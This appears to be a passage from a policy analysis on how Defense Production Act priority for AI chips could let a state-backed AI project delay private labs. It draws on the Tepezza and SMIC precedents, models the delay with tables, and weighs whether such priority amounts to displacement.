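Horizon Therapeutics, which sold the eye disease drug Tepezza, had reserved production slots at Catalent under contract. Catalent canceled them when the government ordered it to put the COVID vaccine first. Horizon Therapeutics (2021) dated the disruption from December 2020 to April 2021, but patients may have gone without the drug for longer because deliveries take time to reach clinics. *Eye disease drug to resupply after COVID-related disruption*, a report from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease center, estimated that about 2,000 people who had been taking Tepezza may have missed more than four months of treatment.

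Horizon Therapeutics' accounts give a rough idea of the financial cost. Its Tepezza sales fell from $344 million in the last quarter of 2020 to $2.1 million in the first quarter of 2021, and even that $2.1 million was an accounting adjustment to the previous year's sales. The lost sales were probably less than the difference of about $342 million, because some patients started or resumed treatment later in the year. In May the company still expected to sell more than $1.275 billion of Tepezza in 2021, up from $820 million in 2020.

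Supply then grew quickly. In March regulators allowed larger batches, so each production slot yielded more vials without anyone building a new plant. By the end of the year the company had also added a second manufacturer. Horizon had reason to emphasize the government's role in its bad quarter, but the canceled slots and the missing sales are hard to explain any other way.

Other drugmakers had trouble too. *Invoking Defense Production Act for COVID-19 vaccines causing shortages of some drugs*, a Becker's Hospital Review article relaying an NPR report, describes Tepezza as one of several drugs that ran short as manufacturers turned to vaccines. The government could reasonably have decided that vaccines mattered more, since thousands of Americans were dying of Covid-19 every day that winter. But the patients who waited had no say in the decision and, like the lab in the earlier example, nothing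 to bargain with.

### Priority for chips

The American evidence on chips is mostly a warning. During the global shortage, GAO's *Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2022) collected 17 experts' views on how to reduce the risks. One passage, which Dodge quotes, warns that using the DPA for defense needs may come "at the expense of some other customer" who is already short of chips, such as a maker of critical infrastructure equipment. The warning seems to be an expert's opinion rather than a GAO finding, and it describes a possible effect rather than a measured delay.

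China may offer the closest parallel to a state-backed AI project. American export controls keep Chinese chip designers from using TSMC, so they rely mainly on SMIC, the country's largest foundry, for advanced chips. The controls also keep SMIC from buying ASML's best machines. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Chinese government had begun to intervene in how SMIC divided its output and was putting Huawei first. Huawei designs AI chips and trains its own AI models.

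The report is plausible, because Beijing has strong influence over SMIC and has long treated Huawei as a national champion. But it relies on unnamed sources. Beijing has published no order or quota, so it is unclear what legal power it used, if any, or how many wafers it redirected. Other Chinese designers of AI chips, such as Cambricon, would obviously lose out because they need the same production lines, but how long they have waited is not publicly known. SMIC is trying to expand, but it cannot easily grow as fast as TSMC without ASML's best machines.

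If the report is right, a government is deciding which of several domestic AI companies gets scarce chips. An American official who gave a state-backed project priority would be doing much the same thing. Under the Fifth Circuit's reading of the Defense Production Act, the official could do this by informal request, without a written rating.

### What carries over to AI chips

A single AI project with a priority rating would be in a strong position, as the atomic bomb project was, because few other AI orders would have one. In 2007 the Pentagon gave mine-resistant vehicles for Iraq a DX rating, which put them first in line for steel, according to the Hudson Institute. A rating would be worth much less if officials gave it to everything in the "artificial intelligence ecosystem", as the 2024 Commission proposed. If factories could make 500,000 accelerators in six months and OpenAI, Google,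 Microsoft and the Pentagon had rated orders for 700,000, unrated buyers would get nothing and 200,000 of the rated accelerators would still be late. The government would then face pressure to divide the chips by quota, as it divided steel in 1943.

The Tepezza case shows that buyers can lose capacity they have reserved. Horizon had guaranteed production slots and lost them within weeks. A private lab with prepaid capacity at an American packaging plant would be just as exposed, although a priority rating would not apply to its capacity in Taiwan. In each American case, most of the production the government wanted was in the United States.

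New supply would also come more slowly than it did for Tepezza, because no regulator can double TSMC's accelerator output per wafer by approving a bigger batch. The Korean War is a better comparison. The Hudson Institute notes that American aluminum production roughly doubled between 1950 and 1954, while the government used the newly passed DPA to encourage expansion. Accelerators go through one or two new generations in four years, so a lab could not simply wait for the extra capacity.

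The project could still copy the District's thrift. Nothing on the market can replace HBM in a modern accelerator the way silver replaced copper in the District's magnets. A more promising option is to look for older accelerators that private labs no longer want before claiming new ones. These would use more electricity for the same work and be awkward to combine into one large machine, but they might serve for testing and smaller experiments.

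In the American cases, the government was not a competitor of the buyers who had to wait. The Air Force did not carry paying passengers, and the government had no eye drug of its own. A private lab, however, might be waiting for chips while the state-backed project used them to build a competing model. A delay could also hurt the lab more. Eastern's jets were worth nearly as much when they arrived 80 days late, and the airline could use them for years, but by the time the lab's accelerators arrived, its rivals could be ordering the next generation.

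## How much computing power the project would gain and private labs would lose

How far private labs would fall behind depends mainly on what share of new chips the project takes and how fast the world's computing power is growing. A simple model gives rough numbers.

### A model of the delay

Without the project, the total AI computing power of private companies would grow by a factor of g in a year. If the project takes a share p of the chips they would have added, their computing power grows by a factor of 1 + (1 − p)(g − 1) instead.

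Suppose computing power doubles in a year and the project takes 20 percent of the new chips. Private companies end the year with 1.8 times the computing power they started with, instead of 2 times. Without the project they would have reached that level after 10.2 months, so they are 1.8 months behind. If the project takes half the new chips, they end with 1.5 times their starting computing power and are five months behind.

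If the project keeps taking a share p of new chips, the chips that private companies owned at the start make up less and less of their stock, and their total holdings approach 1 − p of what they would have been. The delay approaches ln(1/(1 − p)) / ln g years, where g is the factor by which holdings grow each year. If holdings double yearly, that is about 4 months for a 20 percent share and 12 months for 50 percent. Because the delay levels off, labs would not fall further behind every year even if the project permanently took a fifth of new chips.

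AI computing capacity is more than doubling each year. It grew 2.6-fold in one year, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026), written for the research group Epoch AI. Since 2022 it has grown an average of about 3.3-fold a year, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Some labs have grown faster. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025.

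The table gives the delay in months at each growth rate.

| Growth per year | 20% of new chips, after one year | 20%, long run | 50% of new chips, after one year | 50%, long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (simple case) | 1.8 | 3.9 | 5.0 | 12.0 |
| 2.6 (world, latest year) | 1.6 | 2.8 | 4.6 | 8.7 |
| 3.3 (world, average since 2022) | 1.5 | 2.2 | 4.3 | 7.0 |
| 4.0 (OpenAI, 2024 and 2025) | 1.4 | 1.9 | 4.1 | 6.0 |

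For 2027, 2.6-fold annual growth in the world's total AI computing power seems a better estimate than 3.3-fold. Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The total cannot grow at a faster rate than those sales for long.

When total computing power grows faster, the delay for private companies is shorter, but each month of delay means a larger shortfall. After a year of losing 20 percent of new chips, they would have 10 percent less computing power than otherwise if the total doubled over that year, and 12 percent less if it grew 2.6-fold.

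Smaller orders would barely delay private buyers. An order for 100,000 accelerators, about 2 percent of Nvidia's annual output, would delay them by about five days.

The model treats private buyers as sharing the loss equally, but a supplier might divide it unevenly. At 2.6-fold annual growth, the lab that lost a third of its deliveries in the earlier production-line example would be nearly three months behind after a year.

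### What it takes to match the largest lab

Suppose the largest lab gets a share s of the new chips that go to private buyers. The project gets as many new chips as the lab when the project's share of all new chips, p, equals s/(1 + s). If s is 25 percent, the project needs 20 percent of all new chips, because the lab gets a quarter of the remaining 80 percent.

But the lab also has its old chips. If it starts with a quarter of all computing power and the total doubles in a year, it ends the year with 0.45 times the original total, while a project that started from nothing has 0.20. If the total grows 2.6-fold, the lab has 0.57 and the project 0.32. The gap stays at 0.25 as long as both receive equal deliveries, but it matters less as both grow. After two years at the faster rate, the project would have 82 percent as much computing power as the lab.

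To match the lab's whole stock within a year, the project would need a share of sg/((1 + s)(g − 1)). The table uses g = 2.6 and assumes the lab's share of existing computing power equals its share of new private supply.

| Largest lab's share | Project's share to match its new chips | Project's share to match its whole stock after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 15% |
| 15% | 13% | 21% |
| 25% | 20% | 33% |

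At the end of 2025, OpenAI was probably in the first or second row. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI computing power, or about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, measured in 8-bit operations per second. One of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as 2.3, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026).

The 25 percent row may describe the near future better. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, expects OpenAI and Anthropic together to take half of new computing power by the end of 2027, according to the Chinese news item *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司* from 华尔街见闻. If they split it evenly, each would take a quarter.

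The project might not need as much computing power as a private lab, because it would have no paying customers to serve. If the lab in the example used half its computing power to run its products, then after a year at 2.6-fold growth it would have 0.285 left for research and training, less than the project's 0.32.

### If the project's order adds to supply

So far the model assumes that every chip the project gets is one that a private buyer loses. But factories may make some chips only because the project ordered them. If these are a fraction e of the project's chips, private labs lose only p(1 − e), where p is now the project's chips as a fraction of the output expected without the project.

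For example, if the project receives 500,000 accelerators and e is 25 percent, private buyers lose 375,000. With the same e, the first-year delay for a project that takes 20 percent of new chips at 2.6-fold growth falls from 1.6 months to 1.2. If e is 50 percent, it falls to 0.8 months.

There seems to be no published estimate of e for AI chips. In the first year it is probably close to zero, because factories cannot expand that quickly. Suppliers also already have strong reasons to expand. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

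By the third year, e could be well above zero. Chipmakers worry that they will build factories for a boom that then ends. A five-year take-or-pay contract with the government could make it safe for TSMC to build a factory it would otherwise put off. If the project later stopped buying, private labs would get the extra capacity. A priority rating without such a contract gives suppliers much less reason to build, and might make e slightly negative if the rescheduling disrupted production.

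### Epoch's estimate for a national project

In *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, written for Epoch AI in July 2025, Berg and Ho considered a much larger project. They assumed that the US government would start the project, pool private companies' AI chips under it, and spend as large a share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program did at its peak. They estimated that by the end of 2027 it could have the equivalent of 27 million H100 chips and use them for a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 500 times the size of the largest run when they wrote.

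Berg and Ho estimated this scale in two ways, the first based on spending. Apollo's peak share of GDP would be about $244 billion a year today. They assumed three years of spending at that level, with a fifth going to things other than hardware and the price of computing power improving by 30 percent a year. If the chips ran for 100 days at 40 percent of their top speed, they would perform 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations.

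The second method, based on supply, extends the trend in Nvidia's revenue and assumes that the United States will keep its share of the world's AI computing power. This gives 27 million H100-equivalents and about 3 × 10²⁹ operations. The headline figure lies between the results of the two methods.

Berg and Ho also concluded that electricity would not be the main obstacle, since the project's 27 million H100-equivalents would need only 7.4 gigawatts. That estimate looks too low. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts of data centers held about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and at that ratio the project would need about 30 gigawatts. Even if efficiency improved by 40 percent a year, as Berg and Ho assumed, it would still need around 15 gigawatts at the end of 2027. The difference arises mainly because they multiplied the power by 0.4 to reflect that chips in training reach about 40 percent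 of their top speed, but chips running below top speed still draw most of their full power.

They also acknowledged that a war over Taiwan could cut off the chips, that the project's purchases might drive up prices, and that a lab needs time for smaller experiments before it can risk a run this large.

#### What has happened since

The supply of chips has grown faster than Berg and Ho projected. Chipmakers had sold about 16 million H100-equivalents by autumn 2025, so 2.6-fold growth would bring the total to a little over 40 million a year later. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States. That suggests the country would have roughly 30 million, more than a year before Berg and Ho expected it to have 27 million. The comparison is a little unfair, because Berg and Ho counted only Nvidia's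 chips and the newer totals include Google's and Amazon's. Nvidia's part alone might be a little over 20 million.

Nobody has brought those chips together, though, and training runs are still far smaller. In mid-2026, the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, had used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, according to Epoch AI. That is a four-hundredth of the size Berg and Ho described. The largest known data center, which Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana, had about 700,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI found that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, one site would reach 27 million H100-equivalents in mid-2029.

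A project that relied on chip priority would gain computing power more slowly than one that took over existing machines. Berg and Ho estimated that taking over existing machines would alone give the project four to five times the computing power of the largest existing project. Under the model above, a project that took 20 percent of the world's new chips from late 2026 would need about a year and a half to collect 27 million H100-equivalents.

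A fifth of Nvidia's current yearly output is about 1.1 million accelerators, which would cost around $124 billion at Vera Rubin prices, including the surrounding equipment. That happens to be close to the $122 billion that the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP would equal today.

### How much chips decide

A lab that is two months behind in computing power may not be two months behind in what its models can do. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each. He credited rapid algorithmic progress, meaning methods that get more capability from the same number of operations. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, made the same point that day, according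 to the Taiwanese report *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (自由時報, 2026).

A training run of 10²⁶ operations is 1/2,000 the size of the one Berg and Ho described. By their arithmetic, it would need about 13,500 H100-equivalents, less than 1 percent of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025, for 100 days. Equinox, the Energy Department's planned machine with 10,000 Blackwell GPUs, could probably do it in about two months. A state-backed project that had Anthropic's methods would therefore not need chip priority to train such a model. Without those methods, it might use many times more computing power and still produce a worse model.

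Kaplan also compared models by their pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before developers train it further. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than all three but scored only 137. The gains from GPT-4o to o3 came largely from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practices tasks and developers reward good results. In that period, a lab that could not do a bigger pretraining run could still improve its models a great deal.

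That may be changing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, interprets OpenAI's figures as showing that pretraining improved little in the almost three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, but has improved a lot since GPT-5.3. Kaplan's statement also covers only "most" of the year's models. Vladimir Nesov, replying to a post in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), pointed out that the most powerful Claude models may have used more than 10²⁶ operations.

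#### Chips for research

Kaplan still regards computing power as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because it is used for more than the final training run. Researchers test many ideas for each one that works, and every test uses chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models the rate of software progress as proportional to (research labor)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45.

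If computing power grew 2.6-fold in a year and the project took 20 percent of the new chips, labs would end the year with 12 percent less computing power than otherwise. If they kept the same research staff and used the same share of their chips for research, their software progress would then be about 6 percent slower. If the project took half of the new chips, labs would have 31 percent less computing power and progress would be about 15 percent slower. These results are only a guide, because they rely on one modeler's assumptions about how much progress depends on computing power and labor. The slowdown may also be larger, since AI agents now do some of the research labor and need chips too. In the 20 percent case, if labor also fell by 12 percent, progress would slow by 12 percent.

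Some methods also work better with more chips. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a technique that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a very large one 4 times as efficient. A lab with too few chips might try such a technique, see almost no benefit and drop it. A project with plenty of chips could also get more out of published methods than a smaller lab could.

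Labs also need chips to earn money. A lab that cannot serve all its customers has to turn some away or charge more, and may have less to spend on the next year's chips. The loss could be serious for Anthropic and OpenAI, whose spending plans depend on fast-growing revenue. But a shortage would also raise prices across the industry, so a lab with loyal customers might earn more from each chip.

### How labs could work around a shortage

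#### Their own chip designs

A lab that can use several kinds of chip is less exposed to a priority order at Nvidia. Google DeepMind has TPUs, and Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic described in a video for investors how it trains and runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, among others. These alternatives are no longer minor. Broadcom, which helps Google turn its designs into finished chips, shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (Somala and You, 2026). That is the equivalent of 2 million Nvidia H100s, more than OpenAI's entire computing power at the end of 2025.

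TPUs need advanced wafers, HBM and packaging, as Nvidia's chips do. If the government's order only changed which customers Nvidia served first, TPU users would lose nothing. But if Nvidia placed rated orders for extra memory with Micron, or if Taiwan agreed to give the project's wafers priority, TPUs could be delayed. A lab that had written its software for Nvidia's chips would also need time to adapt it to TPUs.

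#### Older chips

Labs can keep old accelerators running longer or rent ones that others no longer want. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data center that its rival xAI had built. The site has about as much computing power as 300,000 H100 chips. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic will pay up to $15 billion a year for it and part of a newer site nearby.

Many older chips are still in use. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts 460,904 GPUs of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, in the systems it tracks. But older chips provide a shrinking share of total computing power. When the total grows 2.6-fold a year, chips installed more than a year ago provide only 38 percent of it, and those installed more than two years ago provide 15 percent. Owners are already using most of these older chips. The hourly price of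 renting a GPU rose about 30 percent between the start of 2026 and May.

#### Rented capacity abroad

A lab could also rent data centers outside the United States, where a rating could not bind foreign owners. Of the computing power sold since 2022, about 10 percent has gone to China and 18 percent to other foreign countries. On the estimate above, that 18 percent is 7 or 8 million H100-equivalents, several times what any single lab had at the end of 2025.

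However, American cloud companies own some of that capacity, and the US government could still pressure them. Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The foreign machines also already have users, and a lab would have to entrust its most valuable secret, the trained model, to data centers abroad.

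#### Outbidding other users

A rich lab may find it easiest to replace lost chips by taking computing power from other private users. Epoch AI estimates that the five leading American developers probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The rest ran smaller companies' models, advertising systems, video recommendations and much else.

Suppose the leading labs would have used 45 percent of private computing power after a year of 2.6-fold growth, and the project takes 20 percent of the new chips. Private computing power then grows to 2.28 times its starting level instead of 2.6 times. The labs could still get all the computing power they had planned for by raising their share to 51 percent, which would leave other users with 22 percent less than they expected. The labs would pay higher rents, but they have a lot of money. Anthropic alone spent nearly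 $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

As the largest labs grow, they will find it harder to replace lost chips by outbidding other users. Patel expects OpenAI and Anthropic to control most of the world's usable AI computing power by 2028, which would leave fewer users to outbid. If the project claimed a fifth of new chips in 2027, smaller AI companies and advertising systems might bear most of the loss, but much more of it would probably fall on the frontier labs if the project made the same claim in 2029.

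## Whether chip priority amounts to displacement

A state-backed project could get ahead of private labs by building a better model or by keeping chips from them. Most plans for chip priority would do some of each, so people can disagree about whether the same order for accelerators is competition or displacement.

### The case that it does

While chip supply is fixed, a project with priority can get ahead even if its work is poor. Suppose the project and a lab each expect 200,000 new accelerators, and a priority rating moves 50,000 of the lab's to the project. The project then has 250,000 and the lab 150,000. If the project's model turns out better, nobody can tell whether that's because its researchers were better or because they had two-thirds more chips.

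When Amazon buys chips that a lab wanted, the lab can compete by offering Nvidia more money, paying earlier or getting its data center ready sooner. None of this works against a rated order. The government pays only the ordinary price, so it never has to show that the chips are worth more to the project than to the lab. The lab bears any losses from the delay, and a court would probably not compensate it.

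The damage could outlast the order, because lost sales would leave the lab less to spend on chips the next year. Lenders would also charge a higher interest rate to a lab whose chip deliveries an official can postpone.

*Stop Misusing and Abusing the Defense Production Act*, a statement from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects to opportunistic uses of the act that reward political connections over productivity. If a priority rating under the act were the surest way to get AI chips, labs would have good reason to spend more on lobbyists.

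### The case that it does not

A lab that loses its place in the queue for new chips keeps its trained models, its researchers, its customers and the chips it already owns. Even if the state-backed project permanently took a fifth of new chips, the delay for private companies would level off at about three months, which a lab with better methods could make up.

Defense priority is also routine. The Pentagon places about 300,000 rated orders a year, and hardly anyone accuses it of driving its suppliers' other customers out of business. Even R Street accepts the act as a way to meet national security needs that the market does not meet. On this view, anyone who buys a product with military uses should expect that the government's orders will sometimes be filled first.

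The Pentagon seldom competes with the customers it delays, which weakens the comparison with routine orders. The point about installed chips holds for OpenAI or Google but not for a startup founded in 2027, which would own no chips. A year's delay to its first delivery could put it out of business before it had trained a model. If chip priority pushed any company out quickly, it would probably be one like that.

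Labs may also lose some control over which customers they serve. In spring 2026 Anthropic wanted to offer Mythos, a model that can find and exploit software vulnerabilities, to about 70 more companies. The White House objected, citing security and a shortage of computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reports that about 50 organizations already had access, including the National Security Agency, and that officials believed Anthropic had less computing power than its competitors. Anthropic answered that "Compute is not a constraint", in a statement quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). Security may have been the main reason for the objection. But if computing power was short, keeping the 70 companies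 out left more for existing users, including government agencies, without any official having to issue a priority rating.

### Five questions to ask of any plan

The two cases describe different kinds of priority as much as they disagree about one. Five questions help to tell a harmless plan from a harmful one:

- Is the priority compulsory?
- How large a share of new chips does it cover?
- How long does it last?
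- Does anyone compensate the losers?
- Is weakening private labs a purpose of the plan or a side effect?

The size and duration of the priority matter most. If the largest lab gets a quarter of the private supply, the project needs 20 percent of all new chips to match that lab's deliveries. With any larger share, the government has given the project a lead in new chips over every lab. At 60 percent, the project would get six times as many as the largest lab. Twenty percent is a reasonable point to start worrying, though no law sets a limit there.

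Brief priority does private companies little lasting harm. Suppose total computing power grows 2.6-fold a year and the project takes 20 percent of new chips for one year, then stops. Private companies end that year 1.6 months behind where they would otherwise have been. A year later, the gap shrinks to about 19 days because the missing chips are a much smaller share of total computing power.

Compensation addresses fairness more than displacement. In a shortage, the lab could not use cash to replace 50,000 missing accelerators. Compensating it with time on the project's machines would do more to keep it at the frontier.

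The lab loses the same number of chips whatever the officials intended, but their purpose helps to predict when they will stop diverting chips. Officials who only want chips for the state-backed project can stop once it has enough, while those who want private labs to be weak have no obvious reason to stop. Supporters of public control have different aims. Dodge wanted a public cloud partly to add competition to a concentrated industry. The journalist Spencer Ackerman's aim is to take control away from private owners. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (October 2026), he argues that a technology this dangerous can't be left to oligarchs.

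### Four kinds of priority

The table applies the questions to four plans. The 60 percent in the last column is hypothetical.

| | Purchase at the market price | One rated order for 100,000 accelerators | Domestic-first export rule | Standing allocation of 60% of new chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Share of new chips | As much as the project can afford | About 2% of Nvidia's yearly output | 1–2% at the present pace of sales to China | 60% |
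| Duration | One contract | Until delivery | Until the government repeals it | Years |
| Compensation for losers | Damages if the seller breaks a contract | Probably none | None, but domestic labs gain | Probably none |
| Weakening private labs | Side effect | Side effect | A purpose, but only for foreign labs | Hard to call a side effect |
| Displacement? | No | No | Not of domestic labs | Yes |

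If the government issued ten rated orders for 100,000 accelerators each in a year, they would take nearly a fifth of Nvidia's output, although each would look modest to the official who signed it. Even a single order could hurt one lab badly if Nvidia chose to fill it entirely from that lab's deliveries. A lab that expected 150,000 accelerators in six months would then get 50,000.

If the export rule displaced any labs, they would be foreign ones, and displacing Chinese labs is close to what supporters of export controls want. The rule would harm domestic labs only if the government also gave the project's orders a priority rating and those orders took more chips than foreign buyers had given up. If the rule covered friendly countries, a French or South Korean lab could fairly say that Washington had displaced it, even though American labs were better off.

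The standing allocation counts as displacement on almost any reading of the term. Under the growth model used for the earlier estimates, private companies would be about six months behind after a year, and the gap would approach a year if the allocation continued. They could still sell useful products, but they would have little chance of catching a well-run project that received more new chips than all of them combined.

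#### A government that buys nearly everything

Even a purchase at the market price, apparently the mildest of the four, can become displacement through size alone. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) considers a "compute reserve", in which one or more governments would buy most or all of the leading AI chips at fair market value, possibly using DPA orders that chipmakers had to fill first. The reserve would then resell the chips, or rent out time on them, at whatever pace it judged safe. It could refuse large sales to buyers it had not vetted. Chips it held back could go to graphics work, less risky AI, or a joint international AI project.

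The chipmakers would be paid in full, so they would lose nothing and still have a reason to build factories. The labs would depend on a single supplier with its own views on how fast they should go. In one of the paper's examples, the reserve reviews the evidence every six months and decides to fill half of each order and hold the rest for at least six months more. If it did this every time and always released the held chips after six months, private labs would settle at about two and a half months behind, at 2.6-fold growth. If it instead gave the held chips to a state-backed project permanently, the labs would end up nearly nine months behind, even though the government would have bought the same chips in both cases.

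One purpose of the reserve would be to slow the labs, but this would be for safety, and the slowdown could apply to everyone. The safety argument would be much harder to believe if officials withheld chips from the labs while their own project trained on those chips without limit. Sastry and colleagues do not recommend a reserve, and they disagree among themselves about which of the paper's ideas are desirable. They note that a reserve would leave existing computing power alone and would not directly affect algorithms or data. They also warn that it could give too much power to the officials who ran it.

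They are similarly cautious about a joint project, often called a "CERN for AI" after the European physics laboratory, in which countries would share the cost of a large computing cluster. A project that answered to many democracies might have a better claim than a company to make decisions for everyone. In the worst case, though, putting AI development in one organization could make it easier for an oppressive government to monopolize the technology.

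### When the labs are the contractors

Many supporters of a national project expect private labs to be part of it. In *IV. The Project*, part of Situational Awareness, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that the leading labs would "voluntarily" merge (his quotation marks) and that Congress would spend trillions on chips and power. He thought the government might set up a joint venture with the labs and cloud companies, and that its relationship with them could resemble the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He wanted the West to combine its efforts and "use every GPU we can find". CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* similarly describes the 2024 Commission's proposal as a centralized, state-led effort that coordinates private companies.

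In a project like this, priority favors the labs inside it over the companies outside. Suppose factories will deliver a million accelerators in six months. Two large labs have ordered 200,000 each, three smaller labs 100,000 each, and other companies 300,000 in total. Each lab that joins gets a priority rating on its existing order and on another 150,000 accelerators that the government pays for. The supplier cuts everyone else's orders by the same percentage.

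| Labs that have joined | Each large lab inside gets | Each smaller lab outside gets |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100,000 |
| One large lab | 350,000 | 81,000 |
| Both large labs | 350,000 | 50,000 |
| Both large labs and one smaller lab | 350,000 | 10,000 |

A large lab starts with twice as many new chips as a smaller one, and gets seven times as many once both large labs have joined the project. The state would then have pushed the other companies out of frontier AI, but not private companies in general, since the two large labs would be better supplied than ever. The extra chips for both large labs would cost about $34 billion, so Congress would have to approve the spending, and the companies outside the project would have a chance to object.

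In one ending of *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast, the United States centralizes computing power and combines the leading projects to give more resources to a single company, OpenBrain. Outside researchers join to help with oversight and safety.

A government might want the labs for their computers as much as for their staff. Berg and Ho estimated that putting the country's existing computing power under one organization would by itself bring larger training runs forward by about a year. They did not predict or recommend this consolidation. Priority for new chips works more slowly, so officials in a hurry might use it mainly to induce labs to merge.

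#### Who ends up outside

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon suggests how a lab could become an outsider. At the February 2026 meeting where Hegseth threatened to use the DPA, officials also threatened to declare the company a supply-chain risk, according to Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026). Bloomberg's *Pentagon Notifies Anthropic It’s Deemed Firm a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the Pentagon confirmed the designation on 5 March. The designation did not take any chips from Anthropic. But if rated orders had been the main source of new accelerators at the time, Anthropic might have lost its supply as well as its government customers when it lost the government's approval.

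Government ownership could also affect who gets priority. In June 2026 President Trump said the government might take stakes in leading AI companies, naming OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. One proposal would have OpenAI donate shares to a public wealth fund, but Anthropic was not taking part, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). A government that owned part of OpenAI would profit when OpenAI got chips before its competitors. Even an honest official would have trouble proving that the shares had not influenced a priority rating.

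In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner expected companies inside and outside the project to develop civilian uses of the technology privately once the most dangerous period was over, which offers some reassurance about the longer term. His precedent was Boeing, which built bombers with the military and later used the technology in the 707 airliner. But Boeing had the advantage of being a contractor. A lab that had spent three years outside the project would enter the civilian market without the insiders' experience of the largest training runs.

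### How labs might respond

Joining the project is the easiest response for a lab whose aims are similar to the government's. The lab would get chips and public money, but it would have to accept more secrecy and less freedom to choose its customers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, seems open to some version of this. According to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*, he said in March 2026 that a government takeover "doesn't seem super likely on the current trajectory" but that a close partnership between governments and AI companies was very important.

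A lawsuit could stop an unlawful order, but if the judge took six months to rule, the project would already have the chips. MLex's *Anthropic could lose billions from US government retaliation, company says* reports that Anthropic went to court over its designation and said it needed relief quickly because it could lose billions of dollars. A lab challenging a rated order would also need a quick ruling, but its legal case would be weaker if the order was for standard chips.

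Companies that benefit from an order can sue too. In 2026, the Energy Department issued a Title I order covering the energy company Sable, which then asked a federal court to confirm that the order exempted it from complying with state law, according to the Roosevelt Institute (2026), a progressive think tank. If that argument succeeds, a lab inside a state-backed project might use it to try to avoid a state's data center rules, while a company outside the project would still have to follow them, even if it were building nearby.

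Lobbying looks more promising than suing, because the labs would have allies in the cloud companies, phone makers and hospitals that would also wait longer for chips under a large allocation. Congress also has to keep renewing the DPA, so opponents would have regular chances to ask for limits, such as a cap on how much of any product one project may claim. They would find support among the act's existing critics. Grabow objects that presidents use it to subsidize favored industries. R Street Institute's *What's the Defense Production Act, and why do we care?* calls the act a "tool of first resort" for politicians who ignore the causes of scarcity. That criticism fits chips fairly well, since a priority rating does not increase supply.

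A lab that moved its headquarters abroad would wait just as long for chips, because a rated order can delay any of Nvidia's other customers, wherever they are. It might also need export licenses for data centers in countries such as Malaysia, where the November 2026 rule exempts American companies. A lab could rent foreign machines without moving.

#### Could the threat be enough?

The first real test does not support Rozenshtein's suggestion that a credible threat might be enough. Anthropic resisted, and the Pentagon carried out its threat to designate the company but, as far as is publicly known, not its threat to use the DPA. The government evidently still wanted Anthropic's models. By the end of April, the White House was drafting guidance that would let agencies get around the designation and use the new ones, including Mythos, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

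A threat to delay chips would be harder to resist. Anthropic lost customers because of the designation but could look for others, while a lab waiting for chips would find no other supplier like Nvidia with accelerators to spare. Each lab would also have to guess what its competitors would do. In the example above, a smaller lab that stays outside loses about a fifth of its chips if one large lab joins, half if both large labs join, and nine-tenths if another smaller lab joins too. Every lab that joins gives the rest a stronger reason to follow, even if they would all have preferred that nobody join.

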